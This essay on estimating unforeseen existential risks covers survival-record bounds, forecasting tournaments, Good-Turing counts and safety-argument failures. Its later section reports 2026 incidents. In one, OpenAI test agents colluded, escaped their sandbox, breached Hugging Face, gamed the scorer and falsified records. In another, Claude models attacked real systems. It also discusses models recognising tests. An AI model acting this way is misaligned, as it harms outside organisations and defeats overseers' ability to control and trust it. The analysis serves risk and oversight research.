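Even a long record of survival might reflect luck more than safety. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that a species must pass a further stage, such as inventing writing or science, before it can examine its history. They model the wait for this stage in four ways: as a single chance event, as an event that becomes more likely over time, as a series of steps, and as a fixed period.

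If the stage is a single chance event, the limits hardly change. Even if science would normally take billions of years to appear, the strictest limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, if species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have only about 1,000 years of history behind them, far less than our 200,000.

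The result is very different if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Every species that can ask the question has then survived at least that long, whatever the level of danger, so its survival is no evidence of how dangerous its world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas both became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Making art takes far less knowledge than dating fossils, but a difference of more than 100,000 years does suggest that chance affects how long science takes to develop.

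Other species provide a separate check, because their extinction would not have stopped humans from developing science. The highest fossil estimate of extinction risk for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, which is well below the two limits based on our own species but somewhat above the limit of 1 in 870,000 based on the whole genus. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years, a rate far below all three limits.

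### Dangers outside the record

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes combined.

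Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. An infection that once killed an isolated group can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that such interactions matter in almost every natural scenario. He adds that a collapse of civilisation could be almost as bad as extinction, and that humanity's long history is a poor guide to it. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its modern global form is much younger.

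A short record can produce alarming numbers on its own. One formula that Baum discusses puts the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in n years at:

P = 1/(3n)

For 200,000 years, this formula gives about 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. The second number is high only because 77 years is a short time. The same formula would give a harmless one-year-old invention a one-in-three chance of ending the world in its second year. The lack of a good record is a reason to be uncertain about new technology, but it isn't evidence that the technology is dangerous.

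### Two figures for unforeseen risks

There are few direct estimates. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance that a human-made risk nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of such a catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent, also over a century. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* gives both estimates and cites a 2018 survey by Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard, who found no source other than Pamlin and Armstrong that considered unknown risks.

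| Cause of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |

Ord reached his figure by judgement, and would have set it higher if he did not expect people to be better protected by the time new dangers appear. The essay does not show how the 0.1 per cent was derived, so it is safest to treat that figure as a judgement too.

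The two columns agree closely only about asteroids, which astronomers can count. For unforeseen risks they differ by a factor of 33, but in both the danger is large compared with most others. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 per cent is about three times the sum of their other figures, excluding AI. Ord ranks unforeseen risks level with engineered pandemics and below only AI.

A reader commenting on the essay suggests another possible source of estimates, the Doomsday Argument, which philosophers and physicists have debated for decades. In its usual form, we treat ourselves as random members of everyone who will ever live. If humanity were going to have an enormous future population, it would be surprising to find ourselves so early, so we should expect a smaller total and an earlier end. Because the argument does not specify a cause of extinction, we could subtract the known risks from its result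 and attribute the remainder to unforeseen ones. But the result depends heavily on prior assumptions about humanity's total population, and the essayist distrusts this kind of reasoning. Estimates of the known risks are also disputed, so subtracting them is unlikely to produce a better number.

### Totals and parts in a forecasting tournament

Subtraction might work better if the same people had estimated both the total risk and its parts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts Clancy used, provides some estimates of both. It ran from June to October 2022, before the rapid advances in AI. According to Clancy, 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists, debated 59 questions. The two groups worked separately at first, then in mixed teams, and participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

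According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. A reader's comment on the announcement lists the superforecasters' medians for three causes:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% |
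| Nuclear war | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% |
| Sum of the three | 0.46% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% |

The estimates for the separate causes add up to less than half of the total. Overlap between the causes cannot explain the gap, because counting a disaster twice would raise the sum. For example, if an AI system designed a deadly virus, forecasters might count the disaster under both AI and pathogens.

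Some or all of the missing 0.54 points may arise because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each fear a different one of these causes, and give it 3 per cent and the other two nothing. The median for every cause is zero, yet the median total is 3 per cent, even though nobody has allowed for an unforeseen danger. This effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of the gap may therefore be a real allowance for other causes, both known ones, such as natural disasters, and unforeseen ones.

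Even the whole gap would be about a sixth of Ord's figure for unforeseen risks. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction, and over a slightly longer period. Still, his figure for unforeseen risks alone is more than three times the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from all causes.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these differences. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member at the institute expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would turn 1 per cent into 0.001 per cent.

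The choice of participants mattered too. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to readers' comments, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so their short-term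 accuracy may reveal little about who is right.

### Do newer dangers look worse?

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* proposes a different way to estimate the risk from unidentified dangers, by extending a trend. In Ord's list, natural dangers have the lowest probabilities. Nuclear war and climate change, which became possible in the twentieth century, have higher ones. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which depend largely on technology still to come, have the highest. If technology keeps producing worse dangers, those that nobody has thought of may be worse still. The essayist finds this argument compelling but is no more than 50 per cent confident that it is correct.

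The trend follows new technology more closely than the date of discovery. Astronomers learned of gamma-ray bursts, a kind of stellar explosion, only in the second half of the twentieth century, and scientists took asteroids seriously as a threat only after 1980. Ord gives both very low probabilities. Physicists have also described several ways a particle collider might destroy the Earth, though most physicists consider the chance negligible. Counting only the dangers that still seem serious makes recent discoveries look worse than they are.

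The rival explanation is that people overestimate any danger they poorly understand, as they may once have done with asteroids. If so, the unforeseen dangers would be no worse than the old ones, and the new dangers already identified would be less serious than they appear.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how estimates change. If people overestimate new dangers at first, estimates should usually fall as evidence accumulates. Estimates of nuclear winter have instead fallen and then risen again, but one example can't show which explanation is right. The survival record also means that estimates for natural dangers must be low from the start, whereas nothing similar limits estimates for new technologies. Part of the trend would therefore appear even if old and new dangers were equally serious.

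The essayist replies that some modern dangers have evidence of their own, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. These near misses are a good reason to think that nuclear weapons raised the risk, but they don't show that the next technology will raise it further.

The essay also considers the possibility that AI will matter more than anything unforeseen. A superintelligent system might take control of the future away from humanity, which few other inventions could do. A friendly one might protect people from dangers they had never imagined. In either case, the unforeseen risk could be very different after such a system arrives.

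### Counting new types of accident

A count of past surprises would be firmer evidence than a trend in people's estimates. Statisticians have a simple method for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N₁ of N recorded events belong to types that have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about:

P(new type) = N₁/N

Suppose a chemical company has recorded 20 accidents. Eight were of types that occurred only once, and the other 12 were of four types that occurred three times each. The chance that the next accident will be of a new type is about 8/20, or 40 per cent.

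To see why, imagine shuffling the 20 accident reports and reading them one at a time. The last report describes a new type only if it is one of the eight, which happens 40 per cent of the time. If the next accident arises in the same way as the others, its chance of being new should be similar. With only 20 reports the estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

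The method does not require anyone to describe the missing types, which makes it attractive for unforeseen risks. But the estimate depends on how finely people classify the accidents. If the company classed each one as a fire, a leak or an explosion, it might find no type that occurred only once, and the estimate would be zero. If it recorded every detail, all 20 accidents would be unique and the estimate would be 100 per cent.

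The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so it fails when a new technology makes surprises more likely. Suppose the company installs new equipment that will cause half of its future accidents, all of types it has never seen. The old records still give a 40 per cent chance that the next accident will be of a new type, but the true chance is now about 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100, or 70 per cent. Similarly, a careful record of industrial accidents up to 1930 would have contained no trace of nuclear fission.

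There are no existential catastrophes to count, so N is zero and the formula gives no value. People can apply it to smaller accidents or near misses, but a new type of accident is usually not a new type of catastrophe, and the formula does not estimate how much harm the next new type will do.

### When a safety argument is wrong

An unforeseen danger can also lie inside a risk that experts believe they have ruled out. Bostrom's example of a hidden flaw, in which a calculated risk of one in a billion became about one in a million, is a case of a general formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument for safety is sound:

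P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in three ways: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation.

Inadequate theories are the most relevant to dangers that nobody has identified. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

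Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail from several kinds of record. Journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though such errors can kill. These are imperfect comparisons for a safety report by a team of physicists, but they suggest that the chance of a serious flaw in such a report is far above one in a billion.

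Their main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a small lump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But any strange matter made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in the collider might leave it almost at rest, making it more likely to react.

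Physicists answered this in 1999 with a longer argument. They estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would produce when they collide in open space, how much of it stars would later absorb, and how many stars would explode as a result. They then used the number of explosions astronomers see to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran. The argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

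The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only on planets that survive. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, because if such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

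This history supports Ord and colleagues' warning that experts can miss a flaw for years. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since the repaired argument gave a lower limit than the original. The estimate of the danger therefore depends largely on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and there is almost no evidence about that chance.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create black holes, to show how much this matters. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of it destroying the Earth must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume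 such a low figure without a further argument.

A physicist might reasonably argue that 0.15 per cent could be too high, because most flaws in a safety report have nothing to do with whether black holes destroy planets, but this is a judgement. It is better to have several independent arguments, because the conclusion then fails only if all of them do. The report on black holes had three. The first was that any black holes should evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would then already have caused visible damage. The third was that if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

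One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism links a pencil to the end of the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their own reasoning could be wrong, but even if the chance of that were 90 per cent, someone who read a report of a one-in-a-billion risk should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

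"Probing the Improbable" gives the Castle Bravo test as an example of a model that left out an important reaction. Recalculations at Los Alamos have since cast doubt on that explanation, so the paper seems to contain an error of the kind it warns about, though the error doesn't affect the formula.

### Background risk and the value of safety

If unforeseen dangers are common, it might seem more urgent to remove the dangers people already know. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed to show why this need not follow. In its simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is:

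V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human existence if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

The same model can separate one known danger from everything else. Suppose the known danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each century, and let b be the background risk per century from all other causes, including unforeseen ones. If the two risks are treated as additive, removing the known danger for this century alone is worth 0.01v/(0.01 + b). Removing it for ever is worth v/b − v/(0.01 + b).

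| Background risk per century | Value of removing the known danger for one century | Value of removing it for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 centuries | 909 centuries |
| 1% | 0.5 centuries | 50 centuries |
| 10% | 0.09 centuries | 0.91 centuries |

The value of removing one danger falls as the background risk rises, because the people saved are more likely to die from another danger soon afterwards. If humanity removed every known danger and the unforeseen risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century, it would survive another 29 centuries on average. At Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1 per cent, it would survive another 999. Neither estimate was meant to apply to every later century, but the difference shows how much unforeseen risk can affect the value of removing known dangers.

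Nine-hundredths of a century is nine years of life for everyone on Earth, which would justify a great deal of effort. Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else, such as reducing poverty. He argues that people who believe the risk is very high are the least justified in making that claim, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

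Many of them believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will become much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth about 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, about 3 if they last ten, and only 0.1 if they last fifty.

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. One reason to doubt it is that safety from the known dangers would not protect people from unforeseen dangers brought by the next technology. For the hypothesis to be true, something has to protect people from dangers in general. Ord expects humanity to put growing effort into protecting itself, and others hope for a friendly superintelligence. Either would have to keep the risk very low for a very long time.

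### The case against putting a number on it

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that the standard definitions of existential risk can support estimates like these. To apply the definition of an existential catastrophe as a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, an analyst must know what that potential is, how large a loss is drastic, and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Two careful analysts can answer these questions differently and reach different estimates from the same evidence. For instance, Cremer and Kemp note that someone who values continued technological progress might see a permanent return to life without industry as an existential catastrophe, while someone who cares more about equality or freedom might not.

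They also question the evidence behind particular figures, such as Ord's estimate for AI, which they trace to a survey of machine learning researchers. They doubt that such a survey can establish whether AI is an existential risk. They consider the line between existential risks and other global catastrophes arbitrary, because nobody knows which disasters would permanently change humanity's course, and economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead.

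One of their proposals is to study the risk of extinction separately from which futures are worth having. The tournament partly did this by asking about extinction, which has a clear definition. Its experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of six, so vague definitions cannot be the only problem. But the criticism applies especially to unforeseen risks. An analyst who estimates the chance of a nuclear war can at least describe the event and let readers decide how bad it would be. With an unforeseen danger, the analyst must guess both how likely it is and whether its consequences would count as existential.

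Cremer and Kemp's objections do not show that the unforeseen danger is small, and leaving it out of a list of risks would amount to estimating it at zero. A range would be more honest than a single figure. It would have to run from at most 0.1 per cent to at least 3 per cent per century, because the two published estimates differ by a factor of 33. A policy that makes sense only at one end of that range relies on a guess about the size of the danger.

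## Observation of AI systems: which dangers did assessments miss?

AI allows a fairer test of foresight than most case histories, because the companies that build the most capable systems, called frontier models, publish lists of the dangers they expect. In 2026, models from two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Nearly everything that went wrong fell into a category already on somebody's list, but the companies had misjudged how soon and where it could happen.

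### How developers look for dangers

A developer first names a danger, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, and then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger safeguards. Testers check whether the model has reached that threshold. They may ask it expert questions, set it practical tasks or try to get round its refusals. They often switch off safeguards present in the customer version to find out the most the model can do.

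The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The table compares the lists that three companies and the European Union had published by the end of 2025, before the incidents.

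| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | Must assess |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Counts as a source of other risks |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Must assess |
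| Loss of human control | Under study | Considered under AI research | Early approach | Must assess |

The lists overlap most on weapons and least on manipulation and loss of control. This may depend more on how easily people can measure each risk than on how dangerous it is. OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that people can measure it. Nobody can measure an unforeseen risk, and some known risks don't meet that criterion either. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list of dangers to study, including models that undermine their own safeguards or hide what they can do.

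The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest duty to look for dangers that are not on the list. The Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Besides the four compulsory risks, companies that sign must look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and consider what has gone wrong with similar models. They must also run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The Code names tendencies that could make a model dangerous, including "colluding" with other AI systems.

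This duty has two weaknesses. The Code does not settle how much searching is enough, which is Munthe's problem of when to stop. The Code also supports a law about models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a prototype used only internally. The model mainly responsible for the more serious of the 2026 incidents was such a prototype.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by using a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,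 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot".

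People had described this type of danger long before. The agents were trying to get a passing score in a way the testers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Cyberattacks were also on OpenAI's list and were the reason for the test.

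The test put the agents under strong pressure to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in.

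The two investigations differ about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes attempts to find solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they already had the answers and expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI also describes this reasoning, but adds that its scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

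METR's account is the more independent, but it has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and stated that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

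### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's own records show most clearly that it misjudged how likely the danger was. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the messages again, but those on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity took down a shared software service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

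Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If that is right, some staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A longer list of dangers would not have helped, because the company was already aware of this one.

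Training had meanwhile made the behaviour more common. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to them. Some agents earned rewards by getting round the limits of their test environment. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that such probing had increased as training went on. The company could have measured this trend in June, but it had mainly monitored the written reasoning of the AI agents its own programmers used.

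The most novel element was how the agents worked together. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The EU Code had already named collusion, but only as an item in a list. METR describes agents with different tasks dividing up the work, with one assigning jobs to many others. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. This useful skill spread to a setting where nobody wanted it, and there is no sign that anyone at the company had expected that.

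### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it examined, its Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything they could reach was simulated. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the tests.

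Each incident involved a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four runs its written reasoning came to identify the target as real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had first described this as unacceptable if the internet was real, then concluded that it was not, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.
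- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it found evidence that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is reasonable for the open connection, which was a human mistake, and for the research model, which stopped. This view fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a real system continued because they thought it was part of the challenge, but its description of the four runs gives that reason for only two.

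Anthropic is also cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best. But the three models faced different situations, and the company warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

A cyberattack by a capable model was a known danger in this case too, and a wrongly connected test computer is an ordinary accident. Anthropic misjudged the risk of the test itself. It writes that an exercise with only fictional targets may seem safe because nothing in it is real, and that it now has to think about such exercises differently.

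Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did harm partly because they mistook the real world for a test. To make the exercise work, the testers had told the models that everything was simulated, which removed a reason for restraint. This problem was less familiar than the one researchers had worried about for years, that a model might recognise a test, behave well until it was over, and then do harm in the real world.

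Publicity helped in this case. Anthropic began a search because of OpenAI's disclosure and found its own incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Old headings, new details

In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the incidents refined the lists but did not expand them, because nobody had to add a new heading. "Cyberattacks" now has to include attacks by models under test, and "loss of control" has to include groups of agents that should never have been in contact.

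Such broad headings leave little out, so it is not very reassuring that the harm fell under one of them. They also give companies little guidance on what to protect. The companies' thresholds were mainly about what a model might do, or help people do, after its release, but the harm came from unreleased models and from tests with the safeguards turned down. A company could have followed its list carefully and still left the test computers poorly guarded.

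The incidents are weak evidence about catastrophes because the damage was limited and mostly repairable, and nobody has reported deaths from them. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody found, so it favours surprises that resemble known dangers. A completely new type of danger might be harder to notice, since people searching old records have to know roughly what to look for.

### What a clean test can show

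Passing a test shows that a model did not misbehave on the given tasks under the test conditions. How well this predicts its behaviour elsewhere depends on how rare any misbehaviour is, whether the model can recognise a test, and how closely the test resembles real use.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, it would have had a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. With 10,000, it would still have had a 64 per cent chance.

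Reading more runs would solve that problem, but it does not help if a model can tell when people are testing it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would cause serious harm in real use, and that a test detects such a model nine times in ten. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the model recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, a clean result lowers it only to about 6 per cent. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however often the company repeats the test.

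Tests also cover a limited range of situations. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached goals together that they could not have reached alone. Testers usually examine one agent at a time, and even many such tests would not have revealed this.

Even the record of a test may be unreliable. The agents in the ExploitGym runs tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Both statements could be true if METR used different records, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

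An alarming test result can also overstate the danger. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses for customers, and their tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The July test therefore probably overstated the danger from OpenAI's released products, but it did not overstate the danger inside the company, where the models ran without those protections.

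The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had described several of these problems. It found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, which meant developers might miss dangerous abilities. It also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards.

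On loss of control, the report concluded that people could still stop current systems, although the systems were getting better at working autonomously. The July breach is consistent with that, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. But OpenAI did not connect the agents with the breach until 20 July, 12 days after they had returned to the internet and four days after Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked.

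Newer evidence suggests that the incidents were not isolated. METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. The researchers would ask what led a model to misbehave and how its training produced that behavior. With a shared log, people could also use Good and Turing's method to estimate how often new types of incident occur.

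### Imagining scenarios and putting a price on them

A log contains only what has already happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to include events that people have only imagined. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those "God alone knows". The aim is to keep moving events from the last group into the list of imagined ones, and to estimate how much each adds to the total risk. The method has five steps, which people then repeat:

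1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI, including who does what and at which points someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters reads the story and estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates.
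5. It publishes the story and the new figures.

The combined estimate is:

Expected yearly loss = λₒξₒ + λᵢξᵢ

λ is the expected number of events per year, and ξ is the average loss per event. The subscript o marks events people have observed, and i marks events they have only imagined.

Suppose AI accidents of a known kind happen twice a year and cost $5 million each. Underwriters also judge that an imagined disaster costing $50 billion would happen once in 500 years. The expected annual loss is $10 million from the known accidents and $100 million from the imagined disaster, or $110 million in total. An analyst who looked only at past events would estimate $10 million. If she added a rough allowance for 30 per cent of the imagined risk, she would estimate $40 million.

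Carpenter and colleagues show that analysts who do not speculate will systematically underestimate the loss in this way. But they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' figure, not the correct one, and assume the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the underwriters had overstated the frequency of the disaster tenfold, the correct total would be $20 million, and the analyst who ignored imagined events would be closer to it than the underwriters.

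The unpacking effect makes such an overestimate a real possibility. Carpenter and colleagues hope to prevent it by separating the writers from the underwriters, who can then treat a frightening story sceptically. They accept that the method could fail if the underwriters were anxious too. Separation would also not correct an error that both groups shared.

A story that specifies the attack, the place and the morning will almost certainly never happen exactly as described, so the underwriters have to estimate how often something similar would happen. It is not obvious how similar an event must be to count. If two stories overlap, adding their estimates counts some disasters twice.

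The main precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the United States government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. This shows that a government can get companies to estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. But the insurers didn't have to estimate the disaster's probability, which is harder to estimate than the losses for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which AI helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon, but they give no figures for it and don't report testing the method on AI.

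The mathematics also assumes that catastrophes occur at a steady rate and that one does not make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues themselves doubt this, because attacks may cluster once somebody discovers a new technique. The Hugging Face breach was such a cluster, with agents passing discoveries to one another within hours.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that a hostile AI system might read the published stories and choose something that nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some stories private. In any case, the formula has no term for events that no human knows about. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios might become overconfident and feel they had covered everything.

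The method's stories may be more useful in practice than its total. In June 2026 a writer at OpenAI who knew about the agents' messages could easily have imagined the agents breaking into another company. The story would have shown a moment when someone could intervene, such as the security alert of 27 June. Someone with the authority to stop the tests would still have had to read it.

### Did the safeguards improve?

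Both companies changed their practices, but their reports mix finished work with plans. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", although several were still in development. The table lists finished and planned changes separately.

| Area | What OpenAI reported as done | What it was still working on |
|---|---|---|
| The tests and the model | Blocked ExploitGym, shut down the prototype and stored it under restriction | Deciding case by case which work could resume |
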